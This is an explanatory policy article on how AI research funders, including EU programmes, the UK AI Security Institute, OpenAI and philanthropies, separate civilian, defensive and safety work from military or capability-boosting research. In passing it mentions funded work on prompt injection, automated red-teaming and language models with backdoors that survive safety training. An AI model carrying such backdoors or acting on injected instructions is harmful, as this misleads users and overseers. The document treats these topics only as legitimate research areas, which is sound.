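# How funders separate dual-use AI research from open evaluation and safety work

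## What dual-use means to a research funder

Dual-use research produces results that suit both civilian and military purposes or, in a broader sense, could be used both to benefit people and to harm them deliberately. Funders of artificial intelligence (AI) research deal with both kinds. Public agencies, charities and AI companies now fund work that aims to make AI systems safer and work that measures what those systems can do. Many of them want to avoid also funding weapons, or methods that a criminal could use. They have fairly few ways to do this: rules on which purposes qualify for money, the wording of calls for proposals, checks on applicants and projects, and conditions in grant agreements.

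The term "dual-use" causes trouble because it has two meanings. Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025), in *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, trace it to the US Office of Technology Assessment, which used it in the 1990s to point out that the technologies behind weapons of mass destruction also had peaceful uses. Specialists in arms control and export control kept that distinction between civilian and military uses. In debates about technology and society, the term came to cover anything with a harmless main purpose that can also be used for harm its makers did not intend, including cybercrime and political manipulation as well as war.

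Research policy has taken on both meanings and added more. CESAER, an association of European universities of science and technology, complains in *Clarifying and optimising civil, dual-use and defence research and innovation* (2026) that officials use the same label for legal compliance, the design of funding programmes, ethical review and governance, which leaves researchers unsure what is eligible. According to ERA Portal Austria (2026), the League of European Research Universities has also asked the European Commission to clarify what it means by research with "dual-use potential" and how that relates to export control.

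### Three distinctions behind one word

A funder who asks whether an AI project is dual-use may have any of three distinctions in mind: civilian versus military use, beneficial use versus misuse, or safety research versus research that makes AI more capable.

Funders usually separate civilian from military research by its intended use. Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme for 2021 to 2027, pays only for work with an exclusive focus on civil applications. The European Commission's guidance note for applicants, *Research with an exclusive focus on civil applications* (2021), allows a project to develop technology that armies could use, as long as the applicants intend it for civil applications. Defence laboratories and navies may take part on the same condition. SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, uses the term "dual-use by design" for the opposite arrangement,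 in which researchers consider and enable both civilian and military applications from the outset. CESAER argues that virtually all frontier science could have both kinds of use, so a test based on potential use alone would do little to separate projects. It would rather have funders rate projects on a scale of closeness to defence and tighten restrictions as they get closer.

The misuse potential of research is the chance that its results, data or tools help someone else cause deliberate harm. *Potential misuse of research* (2021), a companion note from the European Commission, requires applicants to consider what would happen if their results "ended up in the wrong hands", and whether anyone could do harm by modifying or enhancing them. One of the Commission's examples is a team that tests the security of particular airports. The findings help the airports close gaps in their security,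 but would also help an attacker exploit those gaps. The misuse potential is therefore high, even though the work is civilian and its purpose is protective.

Safety research aims mainly to make AI systems less likely to cause harm, whether by accident, through misuse or because a system pursues something other than what people intended. Capability research mainly results in AI systems that perform tasks better. Because the first is defined by its aim and the second by its result, a single project can be both. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) use the term "capabilities externality" for cases where a researcher sets out to improve some measure of safety and also makes the model more capable in general. They do not treat this as bad in itself. A more capable model avoids some failures but can do more damage if it is misused or out of control, so the net effect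 on safety is mixed.

A project can pass one of the three questions and fail another. In one case from chemistry, civilian research failed on misuse. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and Invernizzi, 2022) acknowledges grants from the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences, a civilian health funder. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the team took software for finding new medicines, which normally avoids toxic molecules, and had it look for them. In under six hours it generated 40,000 substances, including known chemical weapons. The team did this as a warning, and the process differed little from the company's ordinary drug work, so a rule about civilian purpose would not have caught it.

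A project can fail the third distinction and still look entirely harmless. Users prefer smarter models, as Hendrycks and Mazeika point out, so training a language model on their preferences across summarising, answering questions and writing code can amount to making it more capable, even though some researchers regard teaching it those preferences as a safety goal. Such a project can be wholly civilian and have no obvious appeal to a criminal, but a funder who wanted only safety research would also have paid for work on capabilities.

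Suppose a navy wants its image-recognition system to raise an alarm when it encounters an object unlike anything in its training data. Hendrycks and Mazeika show that this kind of detection can improve without a substantial gain in general capability, so the work could be fairly pure safety research. But Horizon Europe could not pay for it, because its purpose is military.

Export-control law uses "dual-use" more narrowly than research funders do. EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*, the official summary of Regulation (EU) 2021/821, defines dual-use items broadly as items, including software and technology, that can serve both civil and military purposes. In practice, though, the regulation relies on a list of items that exporters need authorisation to send out of the EU. Its categories include nuclear materials, electronics, computers, information security, and sensors and lasers. Unlisted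 items are controlled only for certain uses, such as chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or military use in a country under an arms embargo. A separate rule covers cybersurveillance items likely to be used for repression or serious human rights violations.

Export controls depend on an item, its destination and its end use, whereas a funder assesses a project, so the two judgements can differ. SIPRI notes that a project funded under a "dual-use by design" call does not automatically fall under export controls, and that basic research is exempt. A project with an exclusively civil purpose can still involve controlled items and need a licence.

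### What evaluation and interpretability projects produce

Much of the research that AI safety funders support is in evaluation and interpretability. Both fields produce things that other people can use.

Evaluation measures what an AI system can do or tends to do. A dangerous-capability evaluation measures abilities that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems. Its basic product is a task, which is a problem with a rule for marking the answer. Scores on a set of tasks let people compare a model with other models or with human experts. When a task requires the system to act, researchers also build a test environment, such as a sealed-off computer network where an AI agent (a system that carries out a job of many steps by itself) can try things without touching the outside world. A model may do badly only because someone prompted it badly, so evaluators also work on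 elicitation, which means writing better prompts, adding software tools or training the model further until it shows its best performance.

Interpretability is research into how a model's internal computations produce its outputs. A language model computes very large arrays of numbers as it turns a question into an answer, and researchers look for structure in them. A typical product is a probe, a small statistical model that takes those numbers as input and estimates some property, such as whether the text given to the language model is false. Researchers also write software that records the internal activity, compares it across inputs, or changes it to see how the answer changes.

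Other people are more likely to reuse these products than the findings in a paper. A developer can turn an automatically marked task into a training exercise by rewarding a model for higher marks. An elicitation method that brings out a model's best performance in a test will also do so for a customer. Someone who can find the internal activity behind a harmful answer has learned where to intervene, whether to prevent such answers or to encourage them. Hendrycks and Mazeika advise safety researchers that good benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) help make a research goal tractable and draw a large community towards it. This should be just as true when the benchmark measures an ability that a funder would prefer nobody to improve.

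### The life of a grant

A funder's options for handling dual-use research depend on when it acts. For example, a university team might want to build tests of how well AI agents find weaknesses in software.

A funder can first restrict dual-use research in the call for proposals, where the scope clause states which research is eligible. A clear exclusion takes little effort to enforce, because researchers whose work it rules out do not apply. It has to be general, since no project exists yet. CESAER would like calls to flag in advance, where feasible, whether export controls are likely to cover the work.

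At the application stage, the funder relies on applicants to foresee possible misuse of their research and disclose it. Applicants to Horizon Europe confirm that their research has an exclusive civil focus and that they will obtain any export licences they need. The European Commission also has them flag possible misuse and describe how they will prevent or reduce it. Misuse involving criminals, terrorists or weapons of mass destruction goes in a table of security issues, and other misuse goes in a table of ethics issues. The software team would have to declare that an attacker might learn something from its tests.

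During screening, reviewers can reject a project, and officials can ask for changes or look into the partners. The order of the checks matters. In Horizon Europe, the civil-focus check is part of the scientific review. The ethics assessment comes after the scientific evaluation and covers only projects accepted for funding, according to the University of Zurich's *Ethics Assessment in Horizon Europe* (2025). Any misuse problem that falls to the ethics reviewers therefore reaches them after the funder has approved the science, when the natural response is to attach a condition.

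The award agreement makes such conditions binding. The Commission's examples of safeguards include security clearance for staff, dummy data in place of real data, an independent security advisory board and limits on who may see certain results. Our software team might have to keep its hardest tasks on a secure server. The Commission can reduce or end the grant after a breach.

During the project, the funder oversees the work through reporting. In Horizon Europe, a project review can check whether the work still has a civil focus and whether the team has met its legal duties. The funder's leverage in a review is the money it has not yet paid, so that leverage shrinks as it pays out the grant.

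The funder has little say after publication, and it has a say at publication only if the agreement provided for one. The team could publish its scores and method but withhold the tasks, because nobody can take them back once they are public.

People who never signed any agreement may later use the work. An AI developer may train its next model on the published tasks, or a military cyber unit may run the tests to choose which model to buy. The Commission sensibly asks applicants to think about risks that will outlast the project, but its two notes describe checks only up to the project's end. An export authority may still be able to stop a particular transfer abroad, but that power belongs to the state, not the funder.

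The Commission does not conclude that a funder's control weakens after the award, but the sequence is hard to interpret any other way. A funder's strongest power is to refuse the money, and it can use that power fully only once, before the award. CESAER describes frontier research as exploratory and uncertain, with paths that split and change as the work goes on, so the funder decides when it knows least about what the team will find.

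### The kinds of funder

Funders differ in what they want to exclude. A civilian agency, such as the European Commission under Horizon Europe or the US National Institutes of Health, spends public money under published rules, and a military purpose may be enough to disqualify a project. A defence agency has no reason to exclude military use, but worries about diversion, the chance that knowledge reaches the wrong users. According to SIPRI, US military and intelligence agencies have long paid for fundamental research with both civilian and military uses in view, whereas many European states have kept military research within a restricted group of institutes. The EU funds military research separately through the European Defence Fund, which dates from 2017.

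Government AI institutes are newer. Britain's AI Security Institute, a state body that studies the risks of advanced AI, also gives grants to outside researchers. The awards in the AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* went to 20 projects, at up to £200,000 each, on protecting infrastructure and other systems that society depends on. In Canada the equivalent institute works through CIFAR, a research organisation, which has announced four alignment projects at $165,000 each for a year, with a possible second year. (Alignment is the effort to make AI systems reliably act as people intend.)

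Philanthropies can exclude whatever research their donors choose. AI companies can also set their own exclusions, and they can offer resources that few other funders have, such as access to their own models. Because they sell AI, they may welcome a capability gain that would worry a cautious charity.

These categories overlap because several kinds of funder may support a single programme. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* is supported by a coalition that includes the British, Canadian and Australian AI institutes, the public research funder UK Research and Innovation, philanthropies such as Schmidt Sciences, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Its first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. OpenAI pledged £5.6 million of the total, according to the UK government's February 2026 press release, *OpenAI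 and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. In the same release, the government promised a second round for the summer, but the institute has since closed applications and thinks a similar programme is unlikely in 2026.

SIPRI warns that money from companies and private donors may be much harder to track and set conditions on than public money. A shared fund might ease that problem if the public partner writes the terms for all the money in it.

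## Funding rules that allow only civilian research

The simplest condition a public funder can set is that research must serve civilian purposes. The EU has applied this condition to its research programmes for about 40 years and began to relax it only in December 2025. The condition is an easy way to exclude openly military projects. It does much less to prevent military use of civilian AI research, because funders check a project's intended purpose, and armies can still use the results of civilian projects.

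### The purpose test in Horizon Europe

Article 7(1) of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/695 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) requires research and innovation activities under Horizon Europe to have "an exclusive focus on civil applications". This restriction applies to the funded activities. The regulation separately defines results as anything a project produces, such as data or know-how, and their use in other research or in products outside the funded work as "exploitation". Article 7(1) does not limit who may exploit results. The programme also promotes open access to publications, and to research data on the principle "as open as possible, as closed as necessary", so a defence ministry can read a typical Horizon Europe paper.

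Applicants for Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions (MSCA) funding make a declaration that rules out activities "intended to be used in military application or aiming to serve military purposes", and scientific reviewers check it. The MSCA blog quotes the declaration in *Is developing materials for defence purposes an eligible topic for MSCA* (2024).

The European Commission's *White Paper on options for enhancing support for research and development* (2024) says that a proposal that includes a defence application should receive no funding.

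Under a civilian-only rule, a proposal to test how well AI agents find weaknesses in software passes if it describes hospitals and banks using the tests to decide which agents to trust. The same proposal fails if it adds that the national army's cyber command will also use the tests, even though the tasks, code and scores would be the same.

Defence bodies face the same test as any other partner. The European Commission's guidance lists the Italian defence ministry among participants. Navies can join maritime security projects because in some countries they also fight crime at sea and carry out search and rescue.

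Funders have decent reasons to judge projects by their purpose. The European Commission points out in its white paper that when a fundamental research project begins, nobody may know where the results will be applied. Later-stage technology built for civilians may also suit an army, with small changes or none. A funder that judged projects by what their results could do would therefore have to exclude a great deal of AI research or ask reviewers to guess. Applicants can at least state a purpose, and reviewers can look for one in the proposal.

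The weakness of these rules is that reviewers rely on proposals written by applicants who know what to leave out. A team with a military user in mind has a reason not to mention that user. Even careful review cannot prevent an honest team with no military user in mind from producing something an army wants.

### The European Defence Fund

The EU pays for military research through the European Defence Fund, whose activities must focus exclusively on defence research and development. The fund is legally one of the programmes through which the EU carries out Horizon Europe, but the EU's regulation sets aside €86.1 billion for the civil side from 2021 to 2027 and €9.5 billion for defence research, and forbids transfers between the two.

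A project openly meant for both civilian and military users fits neither programme. In its 2018 draft of the regulation, the Commission proposed that Horizon Europe should focus on civil applications, but not exclusively. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, made the focus exclusive. The white paper calls this an explicit political choice to treat civil and defence research as separate fields. The previous programme, Horizon 2020, had the same requirement, according to the Commission's explanatory note on it.

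Researchers also work under different conditions in the two programmes. According to the European Commission's white paper, defence ministries are the eventual customers for projects under the defence fund, export controls often apply to the results, and some of the information is classified. For an AI evaluation group that wants outsiders to rerun its tests, those conditions would probably be a bigger obstacle than the fund's defence label.

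But research results can move between the civil programme and the defence fund. Since 2023 one of the civil programme's schemes, EIC Transition, has accepted proposals that build on research from the defence fund, provided that they aim only at civil applications. In the other direction, the defence fund's EU Defence Innovation Scheme had €224 million for its calls in 2023, and some of those calls brought civilian technology into defence. The white paper also describes Commission staff and the European Defence Agency systematically scanning the results of civil programmes for defence potential.

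So a Horizon Europe project could develop a method for testing AI agents under an honest civil declaration, and a defence project could then use it with the Commission's encouragement, without anyone breaking a rule. The exclusive civil focus seems to determine which budget pays for research but to have little effect on how the research is later used.

### The dispute over Israeli participants

The rule's limits are clearest in the dispute over Israel. Israel is associated with Horizon Europe, so its companies and universities can apply on terms equivalent to those for EU applicants. Middle East Eye reports that members of the European Parliament (MEPs) counted 130 projects with Israeli partners, worth about $147 million, that were funded between 7 October 2023 and October 2024.

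AURDIP's *EU-Israel scientific collaborations face criticism over potential military use* acknowledges that most such projects have plainly civilian goals, in fields such as medicine and history. It also names the arms maker Rafael and the Israeli defence ministry among the participants. Ekaterina Zaharieva, the European commissioner for research, claimed in November 2024 that no project of defence significance had received any funding. Her claim and the list of participants can both be accurate under the purpose test, because defence organisations may join civil projects.

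In January 2025, five MEPs from the Left group objected in a written question that Israel Aerospace Industries, the country's largest aerospace and defence company, had received money for some of its dual-use projects since the war in Gaza began (Clausen, Kyllönen and colleagues, 2025, *Horizon Europe funds allocated to Israeli activities*). On 10 February 2025, the Commission answered a different written question about Israeli participation. In that answer, Zaharieva (2025, *Risposta di Ekaterina Zaharieva a nome della Commissione europea*) repeated that all Horizon Europe activities must be civil and said that beneficiaries are responsible for keeping them so. She wrote that the Commission monitors every project and can recover money or end a participant's involvement after a breach, but that excluding participants purely because of their nationality would be discrimination.

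In July 2025 the Commission nevertheless proposed to suspend Israel's participation only in the Accelerator of the European Innovation Council (EIC), which gives grants to start-ups and small companies and buys shares in them. COGERIL's *EU Commission proposes partial suspension of Israel's association to Horizon Europe* links the measure to technologies with potential dual-use applications, "such as in cybersecurity, drones, and artificial intelligence". Universities and researchers would keep their access to collaborative projects. The proposal needs a qualified majority in the Council, while suspending the EU's wider association agreement with Israel would, according to Zaharieva's February answer, require unanimity.

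In July 2025 the Accelerator was subject to the civil-only rule, so any Israeli company it funded had to have an exclusively civil project. The Commission has maintained that the projects complied, but it proposed to exclude such companies anyway because of what their technology could be used for. These positions are consistent, since a company can have a civil project and a product with military uses, but the proposal is harder to reconcile with the view that the civil-only rule is a sufficient safeguard. When the Commission wanted to put pressure on a government at war, it based its proposal on the participant's country and the technology's potential uses, neither of which the civil-only rule takes into account.

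The Commission did not change its account of the projects afterwards. In November 2025 AURDIP (2025), a campaign group, published a passage from a letter in which Zaharieva wrote that all the projects on a contested list had been through ethics screening, and that the evaluators had not concluded that any proposed activity went beyond the exclusive civil focus. The group also reports that, at a meeting, a member of her staff said that "everything that EU does is legal unless proven otherwise" and invited the academics present to send proof. AURDIP complains that the academics had sent evidence months earlier and that the Commission had ignored it.

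This is a partisan account of the meeting, though the letter is consistent with what the Commission had written before. Zaharieva's reply relies on what evaluators concluded about proposed activities, while her critics worry mostly about what the participants can do with the knowledge. Evidence that a defence company could use a result in a weapon would not show that the project had a military purpose, so the two sides could agree on the facts and still disagree about whether the rule had worked.

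### How the EU began to relax the rule

In January 2024 the Commission's white paper put three options out for consultation: doing more within the existing set-up, removing the exclusive civil focus from selected parts of Horizon Europe's successor, or creating a new funding instrument dedicated to research with dual-use (civilian and military) potential.

ALLEA (2024), the federation of European academies, welcomed more exchange between the separate programmes but had concerns about a new dual-use instrument. The university association CESAER stated its preference in the title of *Strengthen dual-use technologies by enhancing EU defence funding* (2024). This approach would have kept the extra money within defence funding.

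The white paper also stated that the EU had no agreed definition of dual-use for research funding. The European Investment Bank had written its own definition, which required most of a project's expected revenue to come from civilian applications. A revenue test is easier to apply to a company with a business plan than to a university laboratory, which may partly explain why the EU's first exception was for companies.

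In spring 2025, the Commission drafted what it called a "targeted exception" for the EIC, as the research policy news outlet Science|Business reported at the time. Parliament and the Council adopted it in December 2025 as *Regulation (EU) 2025/2653 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). Article 7(1) is unchanged. The exceptions are in the article on the Accelerator, whose ordinary support may now include "potential dual-use applications, while advancing civilian application use". A separate strand of equity funding for companies that want to grow may go to critical defence technologies outright.

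The lawmakers' reasons were mainly financial. Small defence companies find it harder to raise money than companies in other sectors, and the European Defence Fund lacked the scale, flexibility and speed to help them. Neither the fund nor the EU's other defence-focused instruments could invest directly in a company's shares. The lawmakers' argument had little to do with whether civilian research can be separated from military research.

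The exceptions came with new limits on who may take part. For defence technologies, a company must be established in the EU, in Ukraine, or in Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein if that country is associated with Horizon Europe. Companies controlled by other countries need guarantees approved by their host state. For dual-use projects, the Commission can exclude some associated countries or foreign-controlled companies if it sees a security reason. The purely civil rule needed fewer such limits because, on paper, it excluded all military work.

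The same regulation lets the Digital Europe Programme, which pays for computing and digital infrastructure, support dual-use projects under all its objectives. The lawmakers also want "AI gigafactories", very large computing centres for training and running AI models, to serve both science and the defence industry. The regulation also allows a project that already has money from another EU programme to receive money from the European Defence Fund, as long as the two do not cover the same costs. Each programme's rules still apply to its own contribution, so the civil part of such a project would still be recorded as civil in the accounts.

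The EIC exception took practical effect on 17 June 2026, when the Commission amended the EIC's work programme. Companies whose business case covers both civilian and defence applications can now apply for grants of up to €2.5 million and equity investments of up to €30 million (European Innovation Council, 2026). Eligible areas include AI, quantum technology, advanced materials and robotics. The EIC also opened a €100 million call for defence companies in fields such as missile defence and drones. Applications are due by 28 October 2026, and results are expected in early 2027. The EIC says this is the first time an EU programme has bought shares directly in defence companies.

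Guidance from the Danish agency UFSN reverses the old test by requiring dual-use applicants to have a credible market in both the civilian and the defence sector. Companies applying under the defence call need not show any market outside defence. A start-up selling tests for AI agents would have lost its eligibility in 2025 if it had named an army as a customer, but to apply as a dual-use company today, it needs an army or a similar customer.

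The Accelerator does not fund non-profit bodies, as SIPRI notes, though companies founded by researchers can apply. A university interpretability laboratory therefore still works under the exclusive civil focus, while a company its members set up to sell the resulting software may plan for military buyers from the start.

Outside the EIC, official language on dual-use research has changed faster than the law. An unadopted draft of the digital, industry and space chapter of the European Commission's *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2026-2027* referred in its introduction to investing in "strategic and dual-use technologies, as permitted by the Horizon Europe regulation". The introduction also included plans for work on making AI safer and on the risks of its misuse. The reference to the regulation matters because Article 7(1) allowed those projects to develop dual-use technology only for civil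 applications.

### The proposal for 2028 to 2034

The Commission wants to go much further in the next programme. Zaharieva presented its proposal in July 2025 and said that Horizon would be "open to dual use by default", Science|Business reported. The proposed budget is €175 billion over seven years, almost double the current one. SIPRI points out that dual use by default goes beyond the options in the 2024 white paper, which considered lifting the civil-only rule in selected parts of the programme.

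A set of amendments by CESAER (2026) reproduces some of the Commission's draft text. Under the draft, the EIC would support defence and dual-use start-ups with an approach like that of DARPA, the US military's research agency. Only countries associated with the EU's planned competitiveness fund for defence activities could take part in the EIC's defence work. The Commission could also restrict participation or protect results where necessary for the EU's strategic autonomy.

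Zaharieva's main argument was that "the division between civil and defence applications is very often artificial", and that Europe must not miss research that would make people safer. This is hard to dispute as a description of technology, and the white paper had made much the same point about AI, drones and cybersecurity. It is a weaker argument against the purpose test, which already lets civil projects develop technology that armies can use. The test excludes work with an intended military user. Governments may well want to fund such work, but that decision depends on their priorities and does not follow from the overlap between technologies.

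Universities have mostly asked for limits. The Guild, a network of research-intensive universities, accepts the Commission's reasons but wants dual-use research to remain a carefully governed exception within a civilian programme. *The Guild urges safeguards as FP10 opens to dual-use research* (ERA Portal Austria, 2026) reports that the network wants defence research kept out of the next programme, known for now as FP10, and scientific excellence kept as the main ground for choosing projects. The Guild also wants dual-use calls to concentrate on technology close to practical use, with very few restrictions on early research.

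CESAER's proposal to rate projects by their closeness to defence has a similar aim, but would attach restrictions to the individual project. That seems to suit AI better. The Guild relies on technology readiness levels, a nine-step scale from basic principles to a working system. SIPRI warns that the scale becomes less meaningful when researchers consider military uses from the start, because even early work may then have a military purpose. The scale is also harder to apply to AI because a developer can sometimes put a method from a research paper into a product with little further engineering.

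A 2025 European Parliament resolution asked the Commission to get the most out of dual-use potential "while maintaining the civilian nature of the next framework programme" (European Parliament, 2025). Christian Ehler, the centre-right MEP who wrote the underlying report, told Science|Business that Parliament's clear position was that the next programme would remain civil (*Research funding has flowed to Israeli defence firms, parliamentary group warns*). By September of that year, Science|Business was describing Parliament as divided. The MEP Eszter Lakos, for example, thought it was time to broaden the perspective after 40 years of purely civilian research.

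René Repasi, a Socialist MEP, asked in Science|Business' *Plan to fund defence-linked research risks damaging openness, academic autonomy and simplification* whether a bigger budget was such a great gift "if it comes with limitations on how research is actually conducted". The draft's provisions on restricting participation and protecting results suggest that his concern is reasonable. If a programme with more military users also had more secrecy, researchers who publish AI evaluations so that others can check them would be worse off, even if their own projects were civilian. MEPs on the industry and research committee raised dual-use again when Zaharieva presented the proposal to them in October, as Agence Europe's *MEPs express concerns about simplification and governance of 'Horizon Europe' 2028-2034 proposal* reports.

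National governments have been more favourable. The Council of the European Union's *EU research and innovation for dual use, security and defence* (2025), a paper for a ministers' debate, argued that Europe should explore synergies between civil and defence research, as other global powers do. Agence Europe's *European ministers in favour of implementing dual-use projects in Horizon Europe programme* reported that on 30 September 2025 research ministers backed such projects in a limited and reasoned way and under conditions, which is narrower than allowing them "by default". The question was still open in the summer of 2026, when ERA Portal Austria described The Guild's paper as a position on the "possible introduction" of dual-use research. Until the two institutions agree on a text, the exclusive civil focus remains the general rule, and it applies to the current programme until the end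 of 2027.

### Civil clauses at universities

Some universities and research institutes have a rule of their own, called a civil clause, that commits them to doing research only for peaceful purposes. According to SIPRI, most German universities and some Spanish ones have adopted one, many in the early 2000s, when funding for military research was rising. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, has had a similar restriction since 1954, when its founding convention barred it from any concern with "work for military requirements".

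A university's civil clause can cover more research than a funder's rule because it applies to the whole institution. Horizon Europe's rule covers only the projects it funds, so a professor with a civil EU grant can take money from a defence ministry for the next project. A university with a strict clause would have to refuse that second grant, as well as any military contract from a private company. The clause still depends on the declared purpose of the research, so it would not stop an army from using a test that the university had published.

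German politicians who want more cooperation between universities and the armed forces have called for these clauses to be removed or redesigned. In a Bavarian case that ended in March 2026, the court concluded that the state could not oblige universities to cooperate with the military but could prohibit civil clauses. A Bavarian university can presumably still decline a particular military project, but the state can stop it from binding all its researchers in advance. Individual departments and professors would then decide on each offer. Some German institutions are considering dropping their clauses voluntarily.

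## What AI funding calls include and exclude

Most funders of AI safety research are not legally required to fund only civilian work, so they decide what their calls for proposals exclude. The Cooperative AI Foundation judges a project by its main contribution. OpenAI excludes one type of security work, while Britain's AI Security Institute describes the problems it wants solved and excludes very little. Few funders limit how much a safety project may improve AI capabilities, and many exclusions are unrelated to risk.

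### Judging a project by its main contribution

The Cooperative AI Foundation is a philanthropic funder of research on what happens when many AI agents interact. Its *Out-of-Scope Topics* lists what it will not fund under one of its calls, including work that aims mainly to make agents more capable "in the absence of a clear safety motivation". A project is also out of scope, "regardless of framing", if its primary contribution is better performance at some task, with safety analysis added later or in a lesser role.

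The stricter sentence matters more because it directs reviewers to what the project will produce, whereas almost any applicant can claim a safety motivation. For example, a team might develop a method that helps shopping agents from rival firms reach deals faster, and add a chapter on how quicker deals might reduce conflict. Under this rule, the foundation should reject the project, even if the team sincerely cares about reducing conflict. The rule also covers the collective abilities of groups of agents, including their general ability to cooperate.

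This primary-contribution test compares the parts of a project with each other and does not limit the capability gain itself. Another team might study how shopping agents drift into fixing prices and design a safeguard that happens to speed up the agents' negotiations. That team would pass because the safeguard is its main contribution, even though a developer might gain as much speed from its work as from the rejected project.

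The Cooperative AI Foundation has been keen to fund the measurement of capabilities. Its earlier call, *Research Grants 2025* (2025), gave especially high priority to understanding and evaluating the capabilities and propensities that matter for cooperation. A benchmark that ranks agents by negotiating skill would probably have suited that call, whereas a method for raising the scores would probably fail the newer test. However, a developer can turn the benchmark into such a method by training an agent on it.

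### OpenAI's exclusion of offensive security

OpenAI launched its Cybersecurity Grant Program in 2023 with $1 million to award in increments of $10,000, as cash, credits for using its models, or equivalents. In the call, OpenAI said it would not consider offensive-security projects "at this time". The same sentence appears in its *Cybersecurity Grant Program application*, a form that mentions thousands of earlier applications, so the exclusion seems to have lasted beyond the first call.

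OpenAI did not define offensive security in the call. The term usually means attacking computer systems, often with the owner's permission, to learn how a real attacker could get in. OpenAI's suggested projects included identifying security issues in source code and patching vulnerabilities automatically. *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) lists detecting and patching vulnerabilities among the company's priorities for new grants. Attackers also start by finding flaws, so they could use such a tool to find vulnerabilities without patching them.

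The awards suggest how OpenAI interprets the rule. *Empowering defenders through our Cybersecurity Grant Program* (OpenAI, 2024) describes some projects that are plainly defensive, such as work at the University of California, Berkeley, on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will process. A Boston University group worked on making language models better at detecting and fixing flaws in code. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology explored how to automate red-teaming, which means attacking a system to test it, and studied how AI agents perform in capture-the-flag challenges, where players look for vulnerabilities in a controlled environment.

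The MIT work develops an attacker's skills, so OpenAI can hardly be excluding all such projects. It seems to exclude projects meant to serve attackers. In practice this is close to the purpose test in Horizon Europe, with "defensive" in place of "civil". Both tests have the weakness that reviewers depend on what applicants say they intend.

By March 2025, OpenAI had reviewed over a thousand applications and funded 28, or less than 3%. With so few awards, reviewers must have rejected most applications for reasons other than the exclusion, which probably had most of its effect by discouraging people from applying.

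OpenAI's cybersecurity programme has no clause against capability gains. Such a clause would fit poorly with the programme's stated aim, which is to "boost and quantify" AI-powered cybersecurity capabilities. OpenAI wanted better measurements partly to make models more effective. On the application form, it invites data on where current models fall short, and applicants accept that OpenAI may develop similar ideas itself. The company can therefore learn about its models' weaknesses even from proposals it rejects.

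### The Alignment Project's open list

The Alignment Project, led by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), started in July 2025 with over £15 million and grew to £27 million as more backers joined. Besides the governments, companies and charities already described, the backers include ARIA, a British public agency for ambitious research, and investors such as Sympatico Ventures. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and shortlisted 101 of the applications.

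UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* covered projects that aimed either to prevent AI systems from carrying out actions that endanger collective security, even when the systems attempt them, or to design systems that do not attempt such actions. The institute sorted its research questions by academic discipline, from the most theoretical to the most empirical. It listed no excluded topics and welcomed projects outside the list as long as they tackled one of these two challenges.

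In *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), UK AISI told applicants that projects on new threats and projects on defences were both admissible if they were relevant to AI safety and could show potential impact or usefulness. It also accepted sector-specific work, in reply to a question that gave national security and defence as examples. A team that wanted to keep a military planning system under human control could therefore have applied in Britain, but Horizon Europe would have had to reject it.

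The firmest exclusions in the institute's answers are about spending. Teams could not use the money for lobbying, staff training, or equipment that would mostly serve them after the project. Proposals had to pass all five assessment criteria, which were relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and capacity. Neither misuse potential nor capability gain was a separate criterion, though some members of the coalition could add their own scoring. The institute left restrictions on publication to be settled case by case.

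One funded project shows what kind of work can pass a relevance test. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are developing a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers during training. Today's optimisers produce strong models, but it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions a training run will reach. The new method follows a known probability distribution, which might let developers steer training towards safer outcomes. UK AISI says the team will also test whether a change to the model's architecture can speed up training and improve performance.

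This project is clearly relevant to the second challenge. The Cooperative AI Foundation's reviewers would find it harder to judge, even setting aside that it does not involve interacting agents. They would have to decide whether its primary contribution was to make model training more predictable or to make it better, and the answer might depend on which experiment worked.

### Calls without a rule on capability gains

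Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder then called Open Philanthropy, published a *Request for Proposals* (2025) for technical AI safety research. The funder expected to spend about $40 million over five months, in grants typically ranging from $50,000 to $5 million. The companion guide, *TAIS RFP* (2025), describes 21 research areas in detail, often with eligibility criteria. None of those criteria excludes a project because it might make AI more capable.

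Open Philanthropy knew that some of the work it wanted to fund could make models more capable. It wanted researchers to use knowledge of a model's internal workings to bring out its best performance in evaluations, and noted that strong versions of this technique could serve as "capability augmentation" after training. It also wanted language models that are weak when they answer at once but much stronger when they reason at length in writing, because people can inspect written reasoning more easily. It required proposals on that topic to go beyond what commercial researchers already had reason to do.

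The requirement that a charity fund only what companies neglect may have some of the same effect as a capability clause. A company that sells AI will pay for most profitable improvements anyway, so a charity that leaves those to companies should add less to the general pace of progress. But the requirement is only about who else would pay, so the charity could still fund a neglected idea that turns out to be profitable.

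Open Philanthropy did not exclude work with obvious misuse potential either. It invited harder, more realistic sets of harmful tasks for testing AI agents, and models with backdoors (hidden triggers that cause harmful behaviour) that survive standard safety training. This work is reasonable to fund because defenders need hard cases to test their methods on. The eligibility criteria require demanding tests, but they do not cover who may later receive the tasks or the models.

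Schmidt Sciences, another philanthropic funder, set out its priorities for this year in *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026). It accepts proposals that match none of its questions word for word if they clearly advance a section's scientific aim. It treats capability side effects as something to study and does not require projects to be free of them to be eligible. For instance, it asks whether giving models a richer internal picture of the world would make them more robust or mainly help them get around constraints.

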